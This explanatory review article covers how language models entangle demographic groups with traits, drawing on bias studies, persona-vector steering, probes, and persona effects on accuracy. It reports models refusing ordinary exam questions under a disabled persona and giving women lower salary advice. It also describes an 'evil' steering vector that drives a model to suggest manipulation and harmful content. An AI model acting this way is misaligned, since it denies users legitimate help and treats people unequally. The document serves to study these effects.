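# How demographic concepts carry character traits inside language models

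## How a model can come to link a group with a trait

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, after training on a vast amount of human writing. In that writing, nurses tend to be women, engineers tend to be men, and grandparents tend to be kind and bad with computers. From such patterns the model learns *group concepts*, which are its internal representations of social groups such as women, Black people or people over 65. It also learns to represent *traits*, the lasting dispositions of character or ability that people ascribe to one another, such as warmth, competence, caution or aggression. A group and a trait are *entangled* if activating the group concept also changes the trait, though nothing in the task calls for it. Over the past decade, researchers have studied how often this happens, how strong the effect is, and whether it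 can be undone.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four widely used models what salary a job candidate should aim for when negotiating. They changed only the candidate's first name and matching pronouns, keeping qualifications, experience and occupation fixed. Across 80,000 queries, all four models recommended higher targets for men than for women. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended queries that stated the candidate's gender, the recommended salary request was $2,408 higher for men.

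Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. The odds of a higher ranking for remote work and parental leave were more than twice as high for women as for men, while stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. The researchers then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with being a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models favoured it for men (a rank correlation of −0.71). No prompt mentioned children, a partner or a wish to work less. A first name was a strong enough *cue* (anything in the text that hints at a person's group) to change the rankings.

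The direction of these differences is more certain than their size. Born and colleagues call many of the effects on single terms modest, and the average salary gap depends a good deal on which models are included. They also used only names that sound white to Americans, so the numbers may not apply to other candidates.

A second case, an experiment on caution, shows that the same demographic label can change a model's answers a lot in one task and not at all in another. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) showed two small open models 400 short biographies and asked what attitude to risk each person would have as an investor. Llama-3-8B labelled 94.5 per cent of the women risk-averse, against 24.5 per cent of the men. They then used a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a given kind of person, to have the model act as the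 person in the biography and split 10 dollars between shares and government bonds. It put an average of 5.11 dollars into shares as a woman and 6.33 as a man. The gender difference vanished in a harder task, which was to weigh a series of gambles against sure payments. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models could not carry a demographic detail through such a complicated decision.

### Stereotypes, warmth and competence

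A *stereotype* is a generalised belief that members of a group share a trait, whether or not the belief has any statistical basis. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, distinguish it from an impression, which is a judgement about one particular person. The salary advice turns a stereotype into an impression. The model associates a name with a group, then applies the traits expected of that group to the candidate without evidence that the candidate has them. A stereotype can also sound like praise, as in "All women are nurturing", but Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, point out that such beliefs still impose a role on people, whether or not they want it or are good at it. Advice to bargain for childcare support can likewise seem favourable while assigning the candidate a caregiving role.

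Psychologists typically describe the content of stereotypes along two dimensions, *warmth* and *competence*. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) argued that people who meet a stranger or an unfamiliar group want to know what the others intend and whether they are capable of doing it. Warmth is perceived intent, and competence is perceived capability. In ratings from nine samples of people, many groups scored high on one dimension and low on the other. Earlier work had mostly treated prejudice as plain dislike, which implied that a group the majority looked down on would score low on both. American respondents rated older people and housewives as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but not very warm. The first combination is associated with pity and the second with envy.

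To explain the pattern, they also proposed that people see a group as competent when it has high status and as cold when it competes with them. On this account, a stereotype depends on the group's position in society at least as much as on what its members do, which is one reason to be wary of treating it as a rough statistical summary.

Language models reproduce much of the map of warmth and competence. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) compares the warmth and competence that six current models ascribe to people from 34 regions. In all six, regions that scored higher on warmth tended to score lower on competence. The correlations ranged from −0.56 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, the only one too weak to rule out chance. If a model had merely learned to like some groups and dislike others, the correlation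 would be positive. Some traits, such as caution, have no obvious place on the map, however. Deas and McKeown cite earlier work in which warmth and competence account for only 54 to 63 per cent of the variation in the stereotypes that language models generate.

### Activations and directions

All of these experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. To find out whether the model links a group concept with a trait internally, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes between input and output.

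A language model passes each word fragment it processes or generates through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for that fragment. These lists are the model's *activations*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per fragment. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the *residual stream*, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed.

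A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A *direction* is a line in that space along which some concept becomes stronger or weaker. Researchers have found usable directions for many concepts, but the idea that every concept has one is a hypothesis. The hypothesis is convenient because it lets researchers study the inside of a model with basic geometry.

Two operations do most of the work. The *projection* of an activation onto a direction is how far the activation reaches along it. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, with the direction first scaled to length 1. The *cosine similarity* of two directions measures whether they point the same way:

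$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, the activation (3, 4) would have a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0), and the cosine between them would be 3/5, or 0.6.

The best-known trait directions are *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The procedure, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out, needs only the name of a trait and a short description. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and one suppressing it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of instruction. Researchers record its activations at a chosen layer, average them over the words of each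 answer, and subtract the mean of the answers without the trait from the mean of the answers with it:

$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

Here *S*⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, *S*⁻ is the set that do not, and each *a* is the average activation of one answer. This difference in means serves as a *steering vector*, a direction that one multiplies by a strength α and adds to the activations to change what the model does.

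$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Lambert illustrates the effect with a vector for "evil". At a strength of 0.5, the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical. At 1.5, the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme and harmful material with apparent enthusiasm. A negative strength reduces the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the method to 53 traits over the same range of strengths.

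Steering tests whether a vector has some causal effect on a behaviour or merely accompanies it, because the researcher adds the vector and sees whether the behaviour follows. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran this test for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, on Llama-3.1-8B and a similar model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They also used projection to monitor the model, measuring how far its activations extend along a persona vector before it starts its answer. This measurement predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. When they steered against an unwanted trait that a model had picked up in training, the trait weakened, but the model also became less capable in general. That loss is an *off-target effect*, a change that steering makes in a behaviour other than the intended one.

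The same subtraction can be used for concepts other than character. For example, instructions to answer as a woman and as a man would give a steering vector for gender.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. Deas and McKeown built probes for the warmth and competence of a user. They had each of three small models write messages from imaginary users with specified traits ("friendly and meticulous", for example), fed the messages back in, and trained the probes to recover the traits from the activations. The probes were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time for warmth and 75 to 85 per cent for competence. When the researchers asked the models, in the user's own voice, whether the user came across as warm or cold, accuracy was close to chance because the models called nearly every user warm and competent. Activations can therefore contain an assessment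 that the model's answers do not reveal. A successful probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. Steering is one way to test whether it does.

A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is a *feature*, which ideally stands for one concept. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it, and they can set it to zero to see what the model does without it (*ablation*). The method does not guarantee that a group and a trait get separate features. If the two nearly always occur together in the texts, the autoencoder may well use a single feature for both, because it has to use few features at a time.

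### A link that comes from the texts

Researchers disagree about how independent such directions are. In *PERSONA* (2026), Feng and colleagues made ten vectors for the Big Five, the five broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality, with one vector for each end of each dimension. The vectors for outgoing and solitary point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.843, and vectors from different dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The remaining correlations have secondary effects on other traits, which Feng and colleagues consider predictable enough to work with. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), however, cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the Big Five directions depend on one another, and a study by Frising and Balcells in which the directions made good probes but rather weak steering vectors. *VSPO* (2026) adds that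 the effect of steering varies with the method of building the vector, the layer and the steering strength.

Some of this is to be expected from the arithmetic. A difference in means picks up every respect in which the two sets of texts differ, including those nobody had in mind. It helps to write this out for a group and a trait. Take an activation *h* and split it into parts:

$$h = G\,g + T\,t + r$$

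The vector *g* is the group direction and *t* is the trait direction. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The number *G* is how active the group concept is, *T* is how strong the trait is, and *r* is everything else.

Suppose a researcher wants a steering vector for "older person", and collects one set of texts in the voices of older people and another in the voices of younger people. Choose the units so that the two sets differ by 1 in average *G*. They may also differ in the average strength of some trait, say caution, perhaps because the older speakers talk about pensions and falls while the younger ones talk about travel. Call that difference *D*. If everything else averages out, the subtraction gives

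$$v = g + D\,t$$

The researcher will label this vector "older person". In fact it is a mixture of age and caution, in proportions that the choice of texts has fixed. Let *D* be 0.6. The length of *v* is then √(1 + 0.36), about 1.17, and its cosine with the trait direction is

$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{D}{\sqrt{1+D^2}} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{1.36}} \approx 0.51$$

Steering with strength 2 produces

$$h + 2v = (G+2)\,g + (T+1.2)\,t + r$$

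so the model receives the two units of "older person" that the researcher asked for and 1.2 units of caution that nobody asked for. Many researchers first scale the vector to length 1. That changes the amounts, to about 1.71 units of group and 1.03 of trait, but their ratio stays at 0.6. No choice of strength gets rid of the trait while keeping the group.

The biographies that Liu and colleagues used could easily introduce a *D*. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote them and included much more than gender and age. One describes a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who follows the stock market closely and is interested in day trading. If Qwen gave hobbies like that to men more often than to women, those details explain some of the gap between 94.5 and 24.5 per cent, and the gender label explains less of it. Comparing all the male biographies with all the female ones cannot separate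 the two effects. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison for age. It assigned GPT, Gemini and Llama an age group, and all three had their highest risk scores when told they were in their twenties.

In theory, balancing the texts solves the problem. If both sets contain the same average amount of the trait, *D* is 0, the vector is pure *g*, and steering along it does not change *T*. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes a careful attempt at balance for the Big Five, with 200 pairs of sentences per trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure so that ideally only the trait differs. For a group vector, the texts must also be matched on traits, which is harder because two sentences can share a length, topic and structure and still differ in how cautious they sound. Swapping only the name in an otherwise identical text, as Born and colleagues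 did, comes close. But even a name can suggest an age or social class, so it is wise to use several.

### A link that the model computes

Balanced texts do not settle the matter, because a model has more than one layer. Suppose that the vector is now perfect, with *D* = 0 and a cosine with the trait direction of exactly zero. And suppose that some later layer has learned to work out the trait from the group:

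$$T_{\text{new}} = T + 0.3\,G$$

In words: for every unit of "older person" in the activation, this layer adds 0.3 units of caution. Now steer with strength 2 along the pure group direction, before that layer. *G* rises by 2 and *T* does not move. One layer further on,

$$T_{\text{new}} = T + 0.3\,(G+2) = (T + 0.3\,G) + 0.6$$

and the model is 0.6 units more cautious than it would have been. The cosine gave no warning, because it compares two directions at one layer and the link lies in what the next layers do with them. Later experiments bear on how often this happens in practice. If the researcher had used the unbalanced vector with *D* = 0.6 in this model, the two contributions would have added up, to 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 units of unrequested caution. Subtracting the trait's projection from the vector would remove the 1.2 and leave the 0.6 in place.

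The result also depends on whether the difference in means is computed before or after the later layer. After that layer, the same balanced texts give the vector *g* + 0.3 *t*, with a cosine of about 0.29, because the model has added its own inference. Two researchers could therefore both calculate correctly, yet one could report that age and caution are unrelated in this model and the other that they overlap.

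These numbers are only illustrative, and in a real model the strength of the link may vary by topic. The value set at 0.3 here could be large for questions about money and zero for questions about cooking. The link seems to depend on the task in Liu and colleagues' work, where the gender difference collapsed in the gambling task even though the models and biographies were the same.

How to address a link depends on where it comes from. Whoever made the vector introduced any link in the contrast texts, and can remove it by using better texts. A link that a later layer computes is part of the model and can operate without steering, because a persona prompt or a first name also raises *G*. In the salary experiment, nobody added a vector, and the male and female versions of each prompt differed only in name and pronouns, so the difference in advice must come from something the models computed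 from those cues.

How the models reached these answers is less clear. They may have followed the chain in the equation above, where the name activates "woman", "woman" raises something like modesty or devotion to family, and that lowers the salary target. Or they may have learned from text about pay that women earn less, and linked the group to the number without a trait in between. The ranking of parental leave above stock options is easier to explain by an inference about the person's priorities, but it does not prove one, since a model could also have learned directly which benefits appear near women's names. Telling the two explanations apart requires studying the models' activations.

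### Origins in word embeddings

Researchers first studied this problem in *word embeddings*, which predate large language models. An embedding gives every word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined an embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News. They projected the names of occupations onto the direction from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the male end. The analogy in the title comes from subtracting one word's numbers from another's. Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "computer programmer" from "homemaker". They also noticed that gender bias can affect how close two words are even when neither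 is explicitly gendered. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because "receptionist" and "softball" both lean female.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned such observations into a test modelled on the reaction-time tests that psychologists use for unconscious associations in people. For a word *w* and two sets of attribute words *A* and *B*, say career words and family words, one computes

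$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(a,w) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(b,w)$$

and compares the average for one group's words with the average for another's. As *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) recounts, male names and words came out closer to career and female ones closer to family. Caliskan and colleagues found the human biases they looked for in ordinary web text, and were careful to say that these differ in kind. Some are harmless, like a preference for flowers over insects. Some are prejudices about race or gender, and some simply record how jobs and first names are in fact distributed between men and women.

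Word vectors also fit the psychologists' model of stereotypes, which places groups by warmth and competence. Fraser and colleagues averaged the vectors of words like "friendly" and "smart" to make an axis for each dimension. They placed 24 groups on these axes using the stereotype words that crowd workers had supplied, and 67 per cent fell in the quadrant that earlier surveys predicted. Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) found that the same two dimensions capture much of the bias about gender, race and age at once, without a list of words for any of these groups (*Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*).

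In a static word embedding, the cosine between the vectors for a group and a trait captures nearly all of the association between them, because each word has a single fixed vector and no later layer computes anything from it. Language models are trained on the same kind of text, and researchers also measure their bias by the angles between vectors, but these models process their vectors through dozens of further layers.

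## Four views of the link between groups and traits

Researchers disagree about where the link between a group and a trait comes from, whether it is always a fault, and how much of what they measure is due to the group. Their positions fall into roughly four views, and one person could consistently hold two or three of them. In the earlier example, a later layer added 0.3 units of caution for every unit of "older person". This number, which we can call *c*, is the strength of the link. None of the researchers puts it this way, but each view can be stated as a claim about *c*.

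- **Inheritance view:** *c* comes from the training text, and it survives when a model learns to reject stereotypes.
- **Separability view:** one can set *c* to zero and leave the group concept alone.
- **Population view:** the right value of *c* is sometimes not zero, because groups do differ in some attitudes, but models make it too large.
- **Cue view:** much of what researchers report as *c* comes from something else in the prompt.

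### Stereotypes inherited from text

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) starts from what models learn to predict. Web text contains stereotypes about speakers of African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. In an extreme case, "Mock Ebonics", writers imitate the dialect to make fun of its speakers. A model trained on such text learns what tends to accompany the dialect, including the ridicule.

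The web also contains a great deal of open racism, yet models express much less of it. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to what developers correct. Developers filter the training text and later train the model on human feedback to make highly rated answers more likely. Both steps work only against prejudice that somebody recognises. People generally know that open racism exists, but few notice when a text treats a way of speaking as a sign of stupidity. The two steps therefore remove most of the hostile statements but leave the contempt for the dialect.

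Hofmann and colleagues compare this with American society after the civil rights movement. Openly racist statements became unacceptable, and most white Americans now report positive attitudes towards Black people in surveys, but inequality continues through less conscious behaviour, such as the choice of where to live. A model that describes Black people positively when asked about them may likewise have learned only which statements are acceptable. The researchers worry that developers, who usually test only for open prejudice, will see it fall and conclude that they have solved the problem.

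Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, make a similar case with persona prompts. Asking a model directly whether Black people are less skilled at mathematics tests what it states about the group, while telling it to be a Black person and then giving it a mathematics problem tests how it uses the group concept. Their tasks include law, physics and programming, where they see no justifiable reason for one persona to score lower than another. They argue that if one does, the model has made an assumption about that kind of person. They conclude that alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, has only a "surface-level" effect.

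The prompt arguably invites the model to guess what the persona can do, because one of the paper's instructions tells it to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". But the words "a physically disabled person" don't imply trouble with algebra, so the model has to supply that assumption itself.

Gupta and colleagues are less definite than Hofmann and colleagues about the source of the link. They write that when a model playing a persona declines to answer, the cause could be the original training, human feedback or a filter the company added afterwards. If feedback had trained the model to respond cautiously to disability, for example, part of the link would come from the attempt to make the model fair.

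### Recognition without stereotyping

Some tasks require a model to recognise a demographic group. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, give the example of identifying minority names in translation or document search. Erasing everything the model represents about race and gender might remove its stereotypes, but it would also remove this ability. Shan and Mueller therefore ask whether the components that recognise a group also produce the stereotype. If they don't, a developer could remove the stereotype and keep the ability to recognise the group.

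They define the question in terms of the *indirect effect* of a sparse autoencoder feature, which measures how much the feature contributes to a particular answer:

$$\mathrm{IE}(f) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid f \text{ active}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid f = 0)$$

In a made-up example, a model asked to pick a gender for "engineer" gives "male" a probability of 0.6 when a feature is active and 0.5 when a researcher sets the feature to zero. The indirect effect is log 0.6 − log 0.5, or about 0.18. For the name "Jack", the probability of "male" is 0.95 either way, so the effect is 0. Ablating this feature would remove the stereotype about engineers without impairing the recognition of names. If the probability for "Jack" instead fell to 0.7, the feature would contribute to both the stereotype and the recognition of names, and ablating it would impair the latter.

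In Shan and Mueller's ideal model, group information affects an answer only when it is causally relevant. They consider gender relevant to matching a name to a gender, but not to matching an occupation to one. The name task serves as a control and matters as much as the occupation task, because damaging a model can also remove its bias.

Shan and Mueller's view is compatible with the claim that stereotypes come from training text, since a model can learn a link from text and still compute it in a separate component. They disagree with Gupta and colleagues about how deep the link goes, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Gupta and colleagues tried to remove the bias with instructions in the prompt, while Shan and Mueller change the activations. Shan and Mueller also concede that race bias is "deeply entangled" with the ability to recognise race, and add that a method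 suited to one kind of bias can make another worse. They defend separation for particular groups and tasks and do not promise a general cure.

### Information about real populations

Some researchers want a model to answer differently for different groups. They use it to simulate survey respondents, which is cheaper and faster than asking people. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) traces the practice to Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, detailed backstories drawn from real respondents. They called a close match between the model's answers and those of people "algorithmic fidelity". *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) connects this work to a wider goal called *distributional pluralistic alignment*, in which a model's answers reflect the spread of views in a population, so a model that gave every group the same opinions would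 fall short.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of such simulations in *Position*. They define bias in a simulation as systematic inaccuracy about a group, and would reduce only the biases that make a simulation less accurate. For example, men made up 90 per cent of Fortune 500 executives in 2024. A model trained to avoid stereotypes might populate a simulated boardroom with equal numbers of men and women, and a study of business leadership would then be wrong. Most American pharmacists were once men, but women are now 60 per cent of the profession, so a simulation that followed the old stereotype would also be inaccurate.

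Prejudice may belong in a simulation. If English people hold mistaken beliefs about the French, Anthis and colleagues want simulated English people to hold them too, because the simulation must accurately represent what English people believe.

They criticize how models do this now. A prompt such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" may lead a model towards text that discusses race, such as a blog post, and away from what such men write about other things. Training on human feedback may also reward a model for guessing the most typical member of the group. They recommend richer material, such as interview transcripts, and advise caution with names, which carry other associations, and with steering vectors, which can have side effects. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) reports a related argument by Wang and colleagues that people rarely state their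 demographic identity when they write, so a text that names a group may well come from an outsider and express a stereotype. This argument supports the inheritance view as much as the population view.

Anthis and colleagues complain mainly of inaccuracy and sameness. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, put the charge of exaggeration directly: models treat identity as more decisive than it is among real people. They compare the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains in the model with the share it explains in people. That share is

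$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

A model can exaggerate the link between groups and traits by making the members of each group too similar, even if it gets the group averages right. Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a ten-point scale, with averages of 4 and 6. The variance between groups is 1. If the variance within each group is 9, group membership explains 1/10 of the variation. If a model reproduces both averages exactly but its answers have a variance of only 1 within each group, group membership explains 1/2 of the variation in its answers, five times the actual share.

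Some group differences that count as faults under the inheritance view are also unjustified under the population view. A real difference in average opinion does not justify a persona failing a physics exam, or a lower salary target for a woman whose qualifications and experience the model already has. One can want a model to reproduce group differences accurately in a simulated survey without wanting its career advice to vary by group.

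### Effects that belong to the cue

A model can learn a person's race or gender only through a cue, which may be a name, a dialect, a past conversation or a label. Researchers usually pick one cue to stand for the whole group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that these cues are interchangeable. If they were, testing a model with a name or with a dialect should lead to the same conclusions about how it responds to Black users.

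Tonneau and colleagues suggest that different cues for the same group might give different results because each cue also carries other information. A first name can suggest social class, rewriting a question in African American English changes its formality and grammar, and an earlier conversation adds length and a topic of its own. A model may respond to any of these differences, and the researcher will still report an effect of race. An explicit label avoids most of this confusion, but few users introduce themselves with one, and more natural cues carry more of this other information. Tonneau and colleagues therefore interpret apparent race and gender effects as responses to particular linguistic signals, not as stable effects of the category.

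Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, likewise caution against claims based on a single cue, especially a very explicit one. Their position is milder because they also report that different cues produce broadly similar answers, even where the cues lead to different conclusions about how groups differ. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, apply a similar caution to personas. They write that it is easy to change a model's answers with a persona but hard to know what the change means. An effect can be "predictable without being portable", meaning that a pattern found with one model and one wording may predict answers to new questions in that setting but be of little use with other models or wordings.

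Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, raises a different doubt, about whether models use the group information they represent. This information is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is *faithful* if groups that give similar answers in real surveys also lie close together in the activations. It is *used* if changing it changes the model's answers. Robbani argues that the information can have some of these properties without the others, and that a model may represent public opinion faithfully yet give nearly the same answers whichever identity the prompt assigns. A faithful representation still supports the population view, since it suggests that the model has learned something true about the groups.

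These two doubts are separate, because Tonneau and colleagues attribute the effects to the cue without claiming they are small, while Robbani argues that they are close to nothing in the models tested. The doubt about cues also fits well with the inheritance view. Hofmann is one of the two senior authors on the Tonneau paper, and the argument about dialect prejudice depends on a model responding differently to a dialect than to the words "Black person".

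### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different predictions on eight questions. Their proponents did not address every question, so some of the predictions are inferences from their arguments.

**Do personas change behaviour?** On the inheritance view, they shift it towards the stereotype, even where the group is irrelevant. The population view predicts changes in opinion roughly as large as those in surveys, with some exaggeration, but gives no reason to expect a change in ability. If recognition and stereotyping are separable, it should be possible to restore the ability a model loses under a persona while it still recognises the persona. On the cue view, the effect is either small or depends on how the instruction is worded.

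**Does the link also run from trait to group?** A model told to be nurturing might start to write as a woman. This needs a separate test because the link can be stronger in one direction than the other. Most nurses are women but few women are nurses, so occupation can be a much better guide to gender than gender is to occupation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the side effects of steering are often asymmetric. The inheritance view predicts a link in both directions wherever the training text supports one. The population view predicts the same, but testing it also requires checking whether each direction matches the statistics. If the mechanisms are separable, it should be possible to raise warmth without making the speaker female. The cue view predicts that the result will vary with the words used for the trait.

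**Do cues change the traits that a model ascribes?** Both the inheritance view and the cue view predict that cues change these traits and that a dialect and a label will give different results. Finding such a difference therefore does not decide between the two views. The inheritance view also predicts that the traits will match a known stereotype of the group, and that hidden cues will bring out worse traits than labels do. The cue view predicts that the differences will follow features such as formality or sentence length, even when the model has not inferred the group. The population view allows for a change only as far as the groups really differ. The separability view predicts that one can stop the change without stopping the model from recognizing the group.

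**What is stored inside?** On the inheritance view, group concepts should overlap with stereotyped traits, or activate them in later layers, even in models that give fair answers. If Shan and Mueller are right, models should use different features to recognise a group and to stereotype it. On the population view, the arrangement of groups should resemble real differences of opinion. Robbani's argument is compatible with all of these results, and implies that none of them would show what the model does with the information.

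**Does steering toward a group change traits?** If later layers have inherited the link, steering will change stereotyped traits even when the vector represents only the group. The cue view attributes these side effects to the texts used to build the vector, so they should change when a researcher builds it from different texts. On the separability view, ablating the right features should keep the trait from changing while the output still reflects the group. The population view predicts that attitudes will change somewhat, and treats the change as a fault when it exceeds the real difference between groups.

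**Is the link exaggerated?** Chen, Zhu and Zheng say models give identity far too much weight, while Robbani says it barely affects the answers. They cannot both be right about the same model on the same questions, but they could be right about different models or prompts. The inheritance view gives a reason to expect exaggeration, because outsiders wrote much of the text about each group. The separability view is compatible with either answer.

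**Can the link be removed?** Shan and Mueller predict that the link can be removed for one group and one kind of task at a time. If the inheritance view is right, instructions and ordinary feedback training will fail, but methods that act on the model's internals could still work. Under the population view, researchers running a simulated survey should correct the link to its true size rather than remove it. Under the cue view, a method removes the link only if it works for dialects and conversations as well as names.

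**Does the link matter when outputs look fair?** On the inheritance view, it matters a great deal, because training produces fair answers to direct questions whether or not it removes the link, and the stereotype can return when a prompt assigns a persona or uses a dialect. Shan and Mueller would want to know which part of the link remains, since the ability to recognise a group is worth keeping. On Robbani's account, information that never affects an answer does not harm the person asking, so researchers should test whether the model uses it. For people who simulate populations, an output can look fair but be wrong, as with the boardroom that is half women.

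## Does taking on a group identity change how a model behaves?

Gupta and colleagues first studied this question in 2023 with four models that are now obsolete: two versions of ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. They wrote 19 personas that varied in disability, religion, race, gender or politics, and tested them on 24 reasoning datasets, mostly exam questions in subjects such as anatomy, law and physics. In the main experiment, they ran the older ChatGPT-3.5 on each dataset nine times per persona, three times with each of three persona instructions. One instruction was to adopt the identity and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity".

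When the model answered as a physically disabled person, it was on average 33 per cent less accurate than when it answered as an able-bodied person. Such a drop would turn 60 right answers out of 100 into about 40. The gap was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. Refusals that cited the disability made up 58 per cent of the persona's errors. For instance, the model answered a legal question by saying that a disabled person could not physically carry out legal research. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it denied that disability affects mathematical ability.

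To look for losses less obvious than refusals, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on only the questions the model had tried to answer as both. On college mathematics, the model still scored 39 per cent lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

Some of these differences match familiar stereotypes. The Jewish persona beat the Christian one in the sciences, and the religious persona lost 69 per cent of its accuracy in college chemistry but showed no clear loss in world history. Other results don't fit them. The "woman" persona had the highest accuracy, although the tests included mathematics, physics and programming, where women are usually stereotyped as weaker than men. The atheist persona did better than the religious one in the sciences, but scored significantly lower than a plain "Human" persona on at least 20 of the 24 datasets. There is no common stereotype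 that atheists do badly in exams. The pattern also changed with the model. In Llama 2, the gap between disabled and able-bodied personas was smaller, while gender made a significant difference on 13 datasets.

GPT-4-Turbo did best. Five of the 12 personas tried on it (42 per cent) scored significantly below "Human", though the overall differences were small. That figure comes from one instruction and one run. The five were the physically disabled person, the religious person, the atheist, the Trump supporter and the Obama supporter. A bias against one political or religious side would not explain why both sides scored lower.

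Gupta and colleagues then tried to remove the effect with extra instructions. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse, or not to make stereotypical assumptions, had little or no effect. Telling it to assume the persona was as competent as any human widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Giving the persona a relevant profession did help, so that "a physically disabled person" became "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. The model therefore still contained knowledge that it had not used under the original persona. This partly supports the separability view, since the persona kept its disability and recovered much of its accuracy. However, the fix only works when the person writing the prompt knows in advance what the task will require.

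### Agents and newer models

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, moved the test to *agents*, models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as typing commands or buying goods in a simulated shop. Before each task, a short scripted exchange told the model that it was now, say, a Muslim or a farmer. None of the 23 personas had any bearing on the tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lost up to 19 points, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, lost up to 26. Both of these losses occurred in a card game, where race and origin had the following effects on the score:

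| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

These scores give little support to Cao and colleagues' explanation that such shifts come from human-like stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini played worst as someone from America. The white persona scored highest of the six in DeepSeek-V3 and lowest in Qwen3. Across the three models, 17 of the 18 persona scores were below the same model's score without a persona. The runs without a persona also left out the scripted exchange, so the exchange itself may lower scores, whichever group it names.

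On the other four tasks, race and origin mostly moved the scores by a few points in either direction. Some of the differences are too small to interpret. With a male persona, GPT-4o-mini reached 88 per cent of its usual score on household tasks. With a female persona it reached 108 per cent, and with a non-binary persona it scored highest. Cao and colleagues link the difference between the male and female personas to beliefs about men and housework. But the scores on this test move in steps of two points, which suggests that it had about 50 tasks. If so, the male persona completed three fewer tasks than the default model and the female persona two more.

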